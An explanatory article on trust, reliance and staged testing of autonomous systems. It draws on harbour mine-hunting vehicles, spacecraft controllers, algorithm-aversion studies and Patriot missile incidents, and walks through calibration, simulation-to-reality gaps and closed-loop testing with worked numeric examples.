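# Staged testing and trust in autonomous systems: how to avoid relying on them too early or holding back too long

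## What do trust, reliance and verification mean for an autonomous system?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without continuous human control. Examples include driverless cars, satellites that steer themselves and software agents that work through tasks on a computer. Developers usually test such systems in stages, starting in simulation and ending in real use. The people who will operate, buy or license the systems watch some of these tests.

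Staged testing is a response to a circular problem. In *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026) explain that nobody trusts autonomous satellite systems enough to test them much, because they haven't been tested enough to earn that trust. They call this the "trust gap" and trace it to a 2023 conference paper on readiness levels for autonomy in space. Caution is reasonable because a bad manoeuvre in orbit can use up the fuel, end the mission or cause a collision whose debris threatens other satellites. But an operator who therefore never hands over control also never collects the flight data that could show whether the caution was right.

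The same circular problem can arise with simpler machines. Suppose a navy wants to search a harbour for mines with an underwater vehicle instead of divers. Radio hardly penetrates seawater, so nobody can steer the vehicle once it has dived, and it has to choose its own path around obstacles. The navy will not send it among live mines until it has a track record, but the only way to build a record in working harbours is to use the vehicle there.

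The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes how an undersea vehicle works as a loop of four steps (observe, orient, decide and act). In the harbour, sonar turns echoes into data (observe). Software compares the data with its map and its model of what mines look like, and labels an object as a mine, a rock or scrap (orient). It then picks the next move, such as a second pass over the object or a return to base before the battery runs low (decide), and the motors and fins carry it out (act). The loop starts again from the new position, so the next echoes depend on the move just made. A fault in one step can spread to the others. One of the Department's examples is an acoustic communications array that interferes with a sonar sensor, although each might work perfectly when tested alone.

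### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Researchers have used "trust" to mean an expectation about what another party will do, a willingness to depend on that party, or the vulnerability of someone who already depends on it. Lee and See reviewed these uses in *Trust in automation* (2004) and defined trust as an attitude. Under their definition, which Hobbs and colleagues adopt for spacecraft, people trust a machine when they expect it to help them reach their goals in a situation where the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose.

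A person relies on a system by letting it act, or accepting its output, instead of acting or checking themselves. An operator who reads "no mines in sector four" and sends no diver to look has relied on the vehicle. Reliance can also be partial, as when the operator sends divers to check every tenth sector. Lee and See distinguished trust, an attitude, from reliance, an act, because other things, such as workload and self-confidence, also affect what people do. Operators may trust an automatic system but not use it because they don't have time to switch it on. A navy with no divers left may rely on a vehicle that its crews distrust.

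The Department of Defense distinguishes trust, which is personal and varies with experience, education, training and personality, from trustworthiness, which is a property of the system that testers can measure more objectively. Its list of the components of trustworthiness starts with effective performance, followed by safety, security, reliability, availability and ease of maintenance. People must also be able to understand the system, the system must report problems it cannot handle, and people must be able to take control when the other qualities fail. Testing assesses trustworthiness directly but affects trust only indirectly, so a crew may trust a vehicle that misses one mine in three or refuse to use one that misses one in a thousand.

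Tate (2021), writing for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that does research for the US government, defines trustworthiness more broadly in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*. In his account, a trustworthy system dependably does its job well and avoids doing harm when people employ it correctly, and the people paired with it dependably do so. His example of a failure on the last condition is a car that drives itself for hours and then needs a bored human to take sudden, decisive action, though its software might meet every other requirement. A harbour vehicle would fail in the same way if it found the mines but reported them in a form that a tired operator misread. Tate's condition is demanding because no one can establish trustworthiness by testing the machine alone.

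Over-reliance is relying on a system where it performs worse than the alternative, and under-reliance is refusing or overriding it where it performs better. Lee and See use the older terms "misuse" and "disuse" for roughly the same errors. Their examples include the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted until it ran aground after its automated navigation malfunctioned and the crew did not step in, and paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

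Both definitions depend on comparing the vehicle with the available alternative. Suppose, as an invented example, that over flat sand the vehicle finds 95 of every 100 practice mines and divers find 85, while among sunken debris the vehicle finds 60 and divers find 80. Sending the vehicle into the debris is then over-reliance, and keeping divers on the sand is under-reliance. If the harbour is half sand and half debris, with mines spread evenly, the vehicle would find 77.5% of the mines overall and divers would find 82.5%, so a commander who looked only at averages would use divers everywhere. Using the vehicle on sand and divers in debris would find 87.5%. If no divers were available, the vehicle might still be the best option in the debris, and relying on it there would not be an error.

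Calibrated trust matches what the system can do in the conditions at hand. Lee and See add the related idea of resolution, which is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. An operator who feels equally confident over sand and debris has poor resolution, even if that confidence matches the vehicle's average capability. More trust is therefore not always better. Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Trust is Enough?*, make the same point about consumer and police technology and treat the questionnaire answer "I trust it completely" as a warning sign. That is a sensible rule of thumb, but nobody can judge whether an answer is too high or too low without knowing how well the system works.

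### Behaviour that depends on its setting

Operating conditions are the weather, terrain, traffic, tasks and other circumstances in which a system is meant to work. For road vehicles, engineers call them the operational design domain. When people say that an autonomous system's behaviour depends on context, they may mean that its performance varies, as with the sand and the debris, or that the right action varies. Slowing down and circling back over a suspicious object is good practice in an empty basin but a bad idea in the path of a ferry. A human diver would infer most such distinctions without instructions. The Department of Defense regards this dependence on context as a basic difficulty in writing requirements for autonomous systems, because the designer has to state when each action is correct and nobody knows all the relevant circumstances in advance.

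Temperature, currents, visibility, bottom type, clutter, nearby vessels and an enemy's countermeasures can all change at once, and the Department estimates that an autonomous system could face billions to trillions of combinations. For example, ten conditions with ten settings each give ten billion combinations, and testing them all at one dive an hour would take more than a million years. Testers therefore have to sample, and to assume that a dive at one setting gives some indication of how the system would perform at neighbouring settings.

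### Why testers cannot check a learned controller rule by rule

That assumption is fairly safe for a simple rule-based controller. One of its rules might be to climb if the bottom is closer than two metres. A tester can read the rule, try it at 1.9 and 2.1 metres, and reasonably expect the same response at 1.5 as at 1.9, because the same line of code handles both. If there are forty rules, the tester checks each one and then looks for conflicts between them.

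A controller trained by reinforcement learning has no such lines. Engineers let it act in a simulator thousands or millions of times. A reward function scores each outcome, and training adjusts the controller's internal numbers to favour actions that score well. The result is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple computing units joined by numerical weights. Hobbs and colleagues give typical sizes of two to six hidden layers with 32 to 512 units each. If every unit feeds every unit in the next layer, the smallest of these networks has roughly a thousand weights between its hidden layers and the largest has about 1.3 million. No single weight contains the rule about the bottom, because the network's behaviour there depends on all of them.

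Hobbs and colleagues note that such a network is typically fixed after training and gives the same action whenever it receives the same observation. A tester can therefore repeat a run exactly and get the same result, but has no reason to extend that result to an observation no one has tried. The Department of Defense gives the example of a vision component that seems to recognise stop signs but actually responds to a certain shade of red, whatever the shape. It would pass any number of tests with real stop signs. Similarly, a mine detector trained mostly on mines lying on sand could have learned to respond to something about the sand.

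Engineers can mathematically prove some properties of neural networks, but according to Hobbs and colleagues the methods still work only for small state spaces and short periods, which makes them impractical for complex spacecraft control. An autonomous system need not use machine learning, but the Department warns that a large, complex program can be nearly impossible to analyse thoroughly even when people wrote every line.

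### Verification, validation and the steps between them

Verification is checking that a system meets its specification. If the specification requires the harbour vehicle to detect a half-metre object at thirty metres, engineers can put such an object in a test basin and measure whether the vehicle does so. Validation is checking that the system fits its real purpose and setting. Here the purpose is to let ships enter the harbour safely. The vehicle could meet the whole specification and still fail validation because the people who wrote it assumed that mines would lie on the bottom, but the enemy buries them.

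Autonomous behaviour is hard even to specify. The Department of Defense describes a team whose requirements for a robot arm include both "the arm shall not contact objects" and "the arm shall grasp the tool", which no arm can satisfy together. If the team instead removes everything it cannot state exactly, the designer no longer knows what the arm is for, and the tester has nothing to verify.

In a simulated test, a computer models some or all of the system's surroundings, hardware or users. Such tests suit the middle of the vehicle's loop, because orienting and deciding happen entirely in software, which a simulator can run through far more harbours than any navy could visit. Hobbs and colleagues criticise the common practice of feeding software pre-recorded data, because a recording does not respond to the vehicle's actions. If the vehicle turns left, the recorded sonar continues as though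 it had gone straight. In a closed-loop test, the simulator works out the new position and returns the echoes that belong there, so testers can see where a series of decisions leads. Closed-loop tests still leave a simulation-to-reality gap, the difference between how a system behaves in a simulator and how it behaves in the world, so the simulator itself needs validation.

A technical demonstration shows a real prototype doing a task live in front of the people who will use, buy or approve it. The harbour vehicle might find six dummy mines on a calm morning while an admiral watches from the quay. Unlike a simulation, the demonstration uses real water, sonar and motors, but it tests only one of those billions of combinations.

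A stage gate is a decision point at which someone requires stated evidence before the system gets more freedom, realism or exposure. The harbour vehicle might move from a simulator to a test basin, then to an empty harbour with dummy mines, and finally to a busy harbour with live ones. Tate describes fielding an autonomous system as a series of such decisions, each with its own assurance case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the system is trustworthy enough for a stated use. Letting the vehicle into a closed test range therefore requires a different argument from certifying it for service. Gates can help overcome the trust gap because each permission can be small enough to grant on limited evidence and still produce some of the evidence needed for the next.

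### Who has to decide

The people around an autonomous system face different decisions, and they need to know different things.

| Who | Decision in the harbour | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | Whether to let a dive continue, and whether to accept "no mines here" or send a diver | How the vehicle performs in today's water, and what it looks like when it is failing |
| Commanders or managers | Whether to use the vehicle for this search, and whether to open the harbour afterwards | How likely it is that the search missed a mine |
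| Regulators | Whether to permit its use, and in which waters and traffic | Whether the evidence meets the law and the safety standard |
| Bystanders, such as ferry crews and dock workers | How to behave near a machine that they did not choose | What it will do when it meets them |

Developers and buyers also make decisions, mostly about cost and liability. Bystanders don't approve the system, but they affect its safety. Tate observes that the safety of a self-driving car depends greatly on how nearby drivers behave, which depends on what they expect the car to do. The same would hold for a ferry captain who meets the vehicle near the surface.

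Tate also separates the commander's needs from the operator's. A commander needs justified confidence that the system is fit for the mission, and test results can supply much of that. An operator needs to rely on the system at the right moments, which also takes training, familiarity and a well-designed display. The public may respond to something different. When American Airlines brought the Boeing 737 Max back into service, it publicised that the first flight carried the company's president, the captain's wife and the first officer's mother. Tate points out that this was irrelevant to regulators but might well have mattered to passengers.

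## Why do people rely too much or too little when a system's behaviour depends on its setting?

People rely on an autonomous system in the wrong conditions when their trust does not change with its performance. Trust can be described by its calibration (whether the level of trust matches capability) and its resolution (whether trust changes as capability does). Lee and See add specificity, the degree to which trust attaches to a particular function or moment instead of to the machine as a whole.

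Specificity can be functional or temporal. A harbour search vehicle might record its route accurately in murky water but mislabel the objects it photographs there. An operator whose trust has high functional specificity would rely on the route record but doubt the labels. High temporal specificity means that trust changes as the situation does. If a ferry stirs up silt halfway through a dive, the operator's trust should drop, then recover once the water clears.

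Resolution and specificity matter little for a machine that works equally well everywhere. If a pump fails on one start in a thousand, in any weather, one level of trust is enough, and an operator who has watched it for long enough will probably arrive at roughly the right one. A vehicle whose performance depends on its setting needs a different level of trust for each setting that affects it. The operator has to learn which settings matter and how well the vehicle performs in each, then recognise them during operation, possibly from a control room with no view of the water.

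People also tend to make a single judgement about a system when several would serve them better. Razin and Alexander (2024), in *Developing AI Trust*, an introduction for military testers, describe research in which users relied on a rough mental picture of an AI system to decide whether to trust it at all, instead of examining each explanation it gave for its advice. An operator who treats the harbour vehicle this way will accept or reject all its reports, even if the display marks some as doubtful.

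### Why an average score can mislead

Suppose the vehicle uses a camera to confirm what its sonar finds. In this invented example, it succeeds in 99% of missions in clear water but only 70% in murky water, while divers succeed in 90% in either. In the navy's home harbour, 20% of missions take place in murky water. The navy would succeed in 93.2% of missions (0.8 × 99% + 0.2 × 70%) if it always used the vehicle, and in 90% if it never did. It would succeed in 97.2% (0.8 × 99% + 0.2 × 90%) if it sent the vehicle into clear water and divers into murky water.

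Now suppose that the navy moves to a river port where half the missions are murky.

| What the navy does | Success with 20% murky missions | Success with 50% murky missions |
|---|---|---|
| Always uses the vehicle | 93.2% | 84.5% |
| Never uses the vehicle | 90% | 90% |
| Uses the vehicle in clear water and divers in murky water | 97.2% | 94.5% |

In the first port, always using the vehicle is better than never using it, but in the second port it is worse, even though the vehicle is the same. Each extra percentage point of murky missions lowers the vehicle's average score by 0.29 points, so the average falls below the divers' 90% once more than about 31% of missions are murky. If a test report gave only the average, the result would therefore depend as much on the water at the test site as on the vehicle. Testers could raise the score from 93.2% to 96.1% by scheduling half as many murky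 dives.

A commander can use an average to judge whether the vehicle is better than divers overall, if the water in service resembles the water in the tests. To decide whether to send the vehicle or divers on a particular day, the commander needs a score for each condition. Even those scores are averages, because "murky" may cover both a light haze, in which the vehicle does well, and thick silt, in which it nearly always fails.

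In this example, over 1,000 missions in the home harbour, a navy that always uses the vehicle has 40 fewer successes than one that chooses according to the water's clarity, and a navy that never uses it has 72 fewer. Each act of over-reliance does more harm, because sending the vehicle into murky water cuts the chance of success by 20 points, while sending divers into clear water cuts it by nine points. But clear missions are four times as common, so under-reliance does more harm in total if every failure is equally serious.

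The operator can choose by condition without judging the water perfectly. If the operator misjudged it on one mission in ten, in clear and murky water alike, the navy would still succeed about 96% of the time. The error rate would have to reach about 36% before always using the vehicle worked as well. Discovering that murkiness is the condition that matters is harder, because the tests also varied in depth, current, temperature and type of bottom.

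### Generalising from the conditions people have watched

An operator who watches twenty missions in clear water has an 82% chance of never seeing the vehicle fail. Those missions provide no information about how it performs in silt, but the operator may well conclude that it works, rather than that it works in clear water. Developers can make the same mistake with far more data. Konaev, Huang and Chahal (2021), in *Trusted Partners*, mention that Uber's self-driving software recognised pedestrians very accurately in simulation but did poorly with people who behaved unexpectedly, as investigators found after one of its cars killed a woman in Arizona in 2018.

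Lee and See's account of trust helps to explain this. People can base trust on performance (what the machine has done), process (how it works) or purpose (what its designers meant it to do). Someone who knows that the vehicle depends on a camera can predict trouble in silt without having watched a mission in murky water. Someone who knows that the designers intended it for clear tropical harbours has a reason to ask about silt. A spectator who has seen only successes can make neither inference. A learned controller makes this worse because even its engineers cannot read its rules, so everyone has to rely more on performance.

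Trust also carries over from one occasion to the next. *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (Dekarske, Kong and Joshi, 2024) describes a 1992 experiment by Lee and Moray in which people ran a semi-automatic pasteurisation plant whose pump sometimes failed. Lee and Moray modelled each trust rating as a weighted sum of the previous rating, the plant's current and previous performance, and its current and previous faults.

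A simplified version of their equation shows how carry-over could affect the harbour. Suppose the operator's trust after each mission equals 95% of the old trust plus 5% of the vehicle's success rate in that day's water, and the operator uses the vehicle whenever trust is above the divers' 90%. After a long clear spell, trust is 99%. When the water turns murky, the operator sends the vehicle on eight missions before trust falls below 90%. The operator then switches to divers, sees no more of the vehicle's work and has no reason to switch back when the water clears. The slow adjustment has produced over-reliance on those eight missions and under-reliance afterwards. An operator who kept separate levels of trust for clear and murky water would not trust the vehicle less in clear water because it failed in murky water.

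Dekarske and colleagues used an online game to test whether people's trust in one agent carries over to the next. Eighty people searched a hidden seven-by-seven grid for odd circles, and a software agent searched alongside them. Each agent's colour indicated what share of its finds it reported (20%, 50% or all of them), but nobody told the players this. After each of 63 rounds of up to 20 seconds, the players rated their trust in the agent from 1 to 9. In the group whose agents changed in capability from round to round, a statistical model that accounted for the order of the rounds described the ratings better than one that treated each round separately. So the players' trust in one agent probably depended partly on the agents they had met just before, even though colour was a perfect guide to capability. The first model was only moderately better at predicting the next rating, and the players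 risked only their score, so the experiment is weak evidence about a naval crew.

### Complacency after long success

Razin and Alexander define complacency as relying on a system so heavily that people overlook its risks and stop monitoring it or thinking about its advice. It can start reasonably, since an operator who checks 100 of the vehicle's clear-water missions will find about one failure and may sensibly decide to spend the time on something else. In murky water, 100 checks would find about 30 failures. But an operator who has stopped checking gets no reminder to start again, because a wrong report of "no mines" looks exactly like a right one.

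A trusting personality is a less convincing explanation. In an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993), cited by Lee and See, people completed a questionnaire measuring their general tendency towards complacency, then watched for failures in automation whose reliability stayed constant. Those with high complacency scores detected 53.4% of the failures, while those with low scores detected 18.7%. Lee and See tentatively suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to circumstances. If so, a navy that rejected trusting applicants might end up with worse operators.

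Long success can also lead people to use a system in harder conditions. Christianson, Cooke and Herdt (2023), in *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming*, discuss "behavioural adaptation", in which people take more risks with technology that they believe is safe. Their examples include drivers with anti-lock brakes, who drove faster and closer to the vehicle in front. The economist Sam Peltzman had found that safety measures in cars did not reduce the death rate, but they acknowledge that later research found a less simple relationship than he had proposed. Still, a navy that had done well with its vehicle might become confident enough to send it out on days when it would once have waited. If that raised the share of murky missions from 20% to 50%, the success rate would fall by almost nine percentage points.

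Organisations can also transfer trust from an old product to a new one. According to Christianson and colleagues, Boeing noticed some problems while testing the 737 Max's flight-control software but trusted it because earlier flight-control systems had been reliable. The new software had to compensate for engines in a new position on the wing, and the older systems' record had little bearing on that task.

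### Rejection after a visible mistake

People can also give up on a machine that performs better than they do. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, tested whether seeing an algorithm make mistakes causes this, in five studies with a total of 2,367 participants. In the first, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers whose task was to predict how well real past students had done, as a percentile of their class, from information such as test scores, work experience and interview quality. A statistical model made predictions from the same information.

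The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. One group saw the model's predictions for 15 students and how those students had done. Another made its own predictions and saw the results. A third did both, and the fourth skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their pay would depend on their own predictions or the model's for ten more students. They earned a dollar for each prediction within five percentiles of the student's actual result.

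The model beat the human forecasters in all five studies, but people who had seen it perform were less confident in it and less likely to choose it than people who had not. This was true even of those who had watched it outperform the human. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake. Pride in their own forecasts cannot fully explain the result, because in one study 354 people chose between the model and another participant. The result also held in two online studies, with 410 and 1,036 people, that used predictions about the ranking of US states instead of student admissions.

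Unlike the harbour operators, the participants in these studies had to choose one forecaster for all ten students, so they could not use the model only where it did well. They were almost certain to see mistakes, because nobody can predict a student's percentile exactly fifteen times in a row. The harbour vehicle fails in clear water only once in a hundred missions, and its operators may not notice when it does. This difference may explain why long experience with one machine leads to complacency and brief experience with another leads to rejection, since people react to the errors they see, which can be a small part of the errors that occur.

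The same person can also make both mistakes in turn. Razin and Alexander describe a bias called the "perfect automation schema", which combines very high expectations of machines with little willingness to forgive their errors. A questionnaire that measures it includes the statements that automated systems perform perfectly and that a system which makes an error is broken. Someone who believed both would leave the harbour vehicle unsupervised until its first visible failure, then refuse to use it. But a vehicle with a 99% success rate will fail sooner or later, so one failure in clear water is hardly a reason to lower the estimate.

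Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey later looked for ways to reduce this aversion. In three further studies, reported in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), they found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it, even slightly. This is useful for a navy whose crews refuse to use a good vehicle. But a feature that makes people more willing to use a machine does not necessarily help them choose when to use it. An operator who can adjust the vehicle's search pattern might become more willing to send it into silt as well.

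### Distrust that spreads from one machine to another

A visible mistake can also damage trust in machines that did not make it, a failure of specificity that researchers call the "contagion effect". In *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems*, a set of slides about a study of fighter pilots and drones, Mator and Piper trace the idea to a 2009 study by Keller and Rice. That study found that errors by unreliable parts of a system lowered people's trust in the reliable parts. In one theory, "component-specific trust", operators judge each machine by its own record. In the other, "system-wide trust", they form one judgement of the whole group, so one bad machine lowers their trust in the rest.

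Mator and Piper designed their study to test whether contagion occurs in experienced fighter pilots as well as in the undergraduates used in earlier research. Sixteen pilots at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base each fly six missions in a realistic cockpit simulator, accompanied by four drones. Nothing goes wrong in two of the missions, but in the other four, one drone falls behind the formation and then corrects itself. The pilot has 20 seconds to report the error before a controller points it out over the headset. At the end of each mission, the pilot picks one of the drones to strike a valuable ground target.

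In some missions all four drones are the same type, and in others two are "Snakes" and two are "Lions". The mixed missions can show how far distrust spreads. If a Snake falls behind and pilots then consistently avoid the other Snake, rather than choosing freely among the remaining three drones, they have extended their distrust to the whole type. The slides were made while data was still being collected and contain no results, so they don't show whether experienced pilots react as students did. The study will also yield only 64 choices after an error (16 pilots with four missions each), which may be too few to detect anything but a strong effect.

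Even if the pilots do avoid the other Snake, that may not be a mistake. Two drones of the same type probably run the same software, so a software fault in one suggests a fault in the other, but a damaged engine does not. The pilots see only that the drone has fallen behind, and cannot tell whether the software or the engine is to blame. Functional specificity matters too, because a brief lag in formation may have little bearing on a drone's ability to hit a target.

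### The Patriot missile system

The US Army's Patriot system uses radar and interceptor missiles to shoot down aircraft and ballistic missiles. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) draws on its author's more than 35 years of work with Patriot as an engineering psychologist. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

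One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that they had adapted the logic of the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system the United States briefly deployed in the 1970s to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard's designers could accept a high risk of error because the alternative was a nuclear strike. Patriot operates in lower, more crowded airspace, where objects are easier to confuse. Early studies, in which Hawley took part, indicated that the automatic mode could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations involving aircraft. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use that mode.

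The Gulf War of 1991 changed the Army's view of Patriot's automatic mode. Iraq was firing Scud ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to manage each step of an interception, so crews switched to automatic. The Army reported success against most of the missiles that Patriot engaged. According to Hawley, self-congratulation led to complacency and then to unwarranted trust in the automatic mode. There had been anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper that applied the research on automation to air defence. He urged the developers of the system and its training to be cautious, but he "got nowhere".

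Patriot's best-known failure of that war had a different cause. A Scud killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, when Patriot failed to engage it. Investigators traced the failure to a timing fault that grew the longer the system ran. A more sceptical crew would probably have made no difference, because Patriot missed a threat rather than making a wrong decision that someone could have overruled. The fault does show that an operating condition can be hard to notice. The time since the last restart affected Patriot's performance as murky water affects the harbour vehicle's, but nobody could tell this from the system's surroundings.

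The crews' reliance on Patriot became an issue during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Patriot shot down a British Tornado and later a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people, after wrongly identifying tracks as missiles. Razin and Alexander write that the operators had the time and means to work out that the tracks were not missiles and to stop the engagements or destroy the interceptors in flight. They did not because they had been trained to trust the system instead of questioning unusual information.

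The second attack happened even though commanders had already become more cautious. After the loss of the Tornado, they kept the launchers on standby while the system stayed in automatic mode, apparently because they wanted a second look before it fired. Electromagnetic interference then produced a false missile track. The battalion-level officer in charge ordered crews to bring the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. But with the system in automatic mode, a ready launcher would fire at once, and one did. Hawley thinks the officer either did not know which mode the units were in or forgot it under pressure. The commanders trusted the system less overall, but the officer did not realise what it would do at that moment.

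Patriot's record in 2003 also depends on which engagements one counts. Razin and Alexander report that it intercepted all nine of the real ballistic missiles it engaged. Hawley counts eleven engagements, two of which hit friendly aircraft. Success against real missiles was poor evidence that Patriot could tell a missile from an aircraft, and the tests had provided little further evidence. Before the war, the Army had intercepted aircraft in a few tests, tracked tens of passes by live aircraft and simulated hundreds of flight paths. During the war, friendly aircraft flew tens of thousands of sorties, many with features that none of those tests had included.

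People who have studied the 2003 attacks disagree about how much blame the crews deserve. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* reports that Michael Vane, then the Army's chief of air defence artillery, was concerned about a "lack of vigilance" and "unwarranted trust in automation" among the crews. Hawley, whose laboratory investigated the attacks at Vane's request, puts more of the blame on the Army for trusting the automation naively and not preparing its crews to supervise it. He therefore considered it unfair when a board of inquiry recommended a reprimand for the officer who gave the "ready" order. Breaking Defense, a news site, quotes his view that an automated system becomes fully automated in practice when its crew has too little training.

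*Machine Failing* (2024) compares the Patriot attacks with three other military cases and argues that choices by the senior officials who bought the software and the contractors who built it were central in each, though it accepts that human error played a part. The explanations are compatible. Razin and Alexander believe that removing any one of several causes would have prevented the deaths. Hawley himself criticises the design because the automatic mode gave operators few chances to influence a decision. An operator who rightly trusted Patriot to hit a missile, but doubted that it could recognise one, could do little about that doubt except halt the whole engagement.

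## How is an autonomous system tested in stages?

Developers usually begin by simulating everything around an autonomous system, then replace the simulated parts with real ones a few at a time. Early tests are cheap and safe, so developers can run thousands of them, but they leave out many real-world conditions. Later tests are more realistic, but they cost more and a failure can do real damage.

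Changing a few parts at a time also makes faults easier to find. If a satellite's controller works on an office computer but fails on the satellite's own processor, the engineers know where to start looking. Without such a clue, faults are hard to diagnose. Suppose the harbour vehicle passes a mine without reporting it. Its sonar may have missed the mine, its software may have labelled it a rock, or the vehicle may have recognised the mine but failed to send the message. The commander sees the same result in each case. Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, therefore argue that testers need to see a machine's perception, reasoning and choice of action, as well as a record of what it did.

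The steps in this table come from the framework that Hobbs and colleagues propose for spacecraft, but they also suit the harbour vehicle.

| Step | What becomes real | Faults it can expose | Faults it cannot expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple simulation | Only the decision-making software | Poor strategies, and rare conditions that defeat the controller | Anything the textbook equations leave out |
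| Detailed simulation | Still nothing physical, but the models match measured data more closely | Motors that reach their limits, and subsystems that interfere with each other | Errors in the models, and timing on the real computer |
| Processor in the loop | The onboard computer and its message formats | Late or badly timed commands, and software that cannot communicate | Faults in wiring, sensors and motors |
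| Hardware in the loop | Control boards, motors and some sensors | Bad connections, and parts that respond differently from their models | Problems that arise when the whole vehicle moves |
| Physical emulation | Motion and sensor noise in a laboratory | Cameras confused by what they see, and trouble when objects touch | Effects that a laboratory cannot copy |
| People in the loop | Operators and their displays | Confusing displays, excessive workload and clumsy handovers | How people behave after months of use or in real danger |
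| Limited live use | The whole system and its setting | Faults that need everything to be present at once | Faults in conditions that did not occur |

### Simulation and its gap from reality

A simple simulation of a satellite may consist of little more than textbook equations for a rotating body. It runs fast enough for developers to train a learned controller in it and then test the controller from thousands of starting conditions. Drawing these conditions at random shows typical performance but is a slow way to find rare failures. A combination that comes up once in 10,000 draws has about a 10% chance of appearing in a batch of 1,000. Developers therefore also use adaptive stress testing, in which a search algorithm looks for conditions that make the controller fail. Hobbs and colleagues don't expect the controller to be perfect at this stage, but if it performs badly even in a simple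 simulation, it needs a better design or better training before anyone pays for more realistic tests.

A detailed simulation adds models of the satellite's parts, and engineers check these models against data from real spacecraft. One such part is the reaction wheel, a wheel inside the satellite that spins faster in one direction to turn the satellite in the other. Unlike a simple simulation, a detailed one limits how fast the wheel can spin. Once the wheel reaches its top speed, it can no longer turn the satellite that way, so a controller that depends on long, fast turns will fail in the detailed simulation.

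Even a detailed simulation leaves out some forces, sensor noise and motor limits, which produces the simulation-to-reality gap. Learned controllers are particularly vulnerable to it, because training rewards whatever scores well in the simulator, including actions that work only because of the simulator's errors. More detail narrows the gap but slows training, which can take millions of runs. As a compromise, developers can start training on a simple model and finish on a detailed one.

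Developers can also test the controller in the real world and, if it fails, work out what the simulator lacked, add the missing element and train again. Hobbs and colleagues think this trial and error may be acceptable for robots on the ground, where a fall may require only a repair. In orbit, the first failure may end the mission, so they want to introduce the real processor, hardware and disturbances before launch.

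Testers need real data from the same task to measure the gap between simulated and real performance. The Department of Defense recommends comparing the spread of the results as well as the average. Suppose the harbour vehicle should stop two metres from an object, and does so on average in both the simulator and the test basin. If the simulated distances range from 1.9 to 2.1 metres and the real ones from zero to four, the real vehicle sometimes hits the object even though the averages match. The Department treats simulation as a complement to live testing, and lists relying too heavily on simulated results as a risk.

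### Adding real parts

In a processor-in-the-loop test, the software runs on the computer that will fly on the satellite, and a simulator supplies everything else. The simulator sends sensor readings in the satellite's format, the processor returns a command, and the simulator calculates the effect. Engineers have long tested flight processors by giving them inputs and measuring speed and memory use. Those tests could confirm that the software ran on time, but not that it made good decisions.

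A hardware-in-the-loop test adds real components that exchange signals with the simulated vehicle. Hobbs and colleagues connected the processor to a copy of the satellite's control board, which drove reaction wheels. The board sent signals back to a simulator, which calculated how the satellite would have turned. Such a test can reveal that a wheel responds more slowly than its model predicts. But the satellite's motion is simulated, so the result depends on the simulator's equations. The team had not yet measured the forces the hardware produced or tested how the controller would respond to faulty components.

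Physical emulation tests the system on hardware that really moves. A mock satellite can rest on an air bearing, which lets it rotate with very little friction, or a robotic arm can carry it along a path that a simulator calculates. Engineers scale down the distances, so that 1,000 metres in space might become one metre in the laboratory. They can also speed up time, so that an hour takes a minute. The arm never follows its path exactly, and at this scale an error of a centimetre in the laboratory becomes ten metres in the simulated orbit. Hobbs and colleagues value these errors as a test of whether the controller can cope with noise. The test is severe but not necessarily realistic, because a robotic arm and a real satellite may go wrong in different ways. Emulation is most useful for testing cameras, which need a real scene, and for repair or refuelling missions, in which two spacecraft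 touch.

Tests with people in the loop can take place at any stage. Hobbs and colleagues advise starting them with early prototypes, so that operators' comments can still influence the design. Testers can measure how busy the operators are, check whether they know what the system is doing, and practise handing control back and forth. Later, trainers can use the same equipment to show new operators the system's normal behaviour and its limits.

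Limited live use exposes a system to real conditions and consequences all at once, so developers try to start with tasks whose failures they can tolerate. Early experiments with AI in space have focused on attitude control, which means controlling the direction a spacecraft points. A satellite that points the wrong way may lose power or contact with the ground, whereas a mistake in changing orbit may cause a collision. Pointing is also easier to learn, because it involves three kinds of motion instead of six.

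### Why the system's decisions must affect the simulation

A recording does not respond to a controller's actions, so a controller can pass every test on recorded data and still fail in a closed loop, where its actions affect its later inputs.

Suppose a satellite points 10 degrees to the right of its target, and at each step its controller turns it back by the full error in the latest reading. With up-to-date readings, the satellite reaches the target in one step. If the onboard computer is slow and every reading is one step old, the first turn still brings the satellite to the target, but the next reading shows the old error, so the controller turns it another 10 degrees and overshoots. The error runs 10, 0, −10, −10, 0, 10, 10, 0 degrees, and the pattern repeats indefinitely.

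A tester who plays back a recording and checks each command against the reading that prompted it will find every command correct, because the fault is in the timing and appears only when the commands move the satellite. A closed-loop test on an office computer might also miss the fault, because that computer could be fast enough to keep the readings current. To find it, the tester needs to run a closed-loop test on the real processor.

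Recorded data is still useful for testing perception. NASA's terrain-relative navigation system, which guides a lander by comparing the ground below with a map, first ran on images from earlier Mars landings. Fixed images are enough to test whether software can recognise a crater, but testing whether the lander will reach a safe spot requires images that respond to its movements, because each correction changes what the camera sees next.

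### A learned controller on a small satellite

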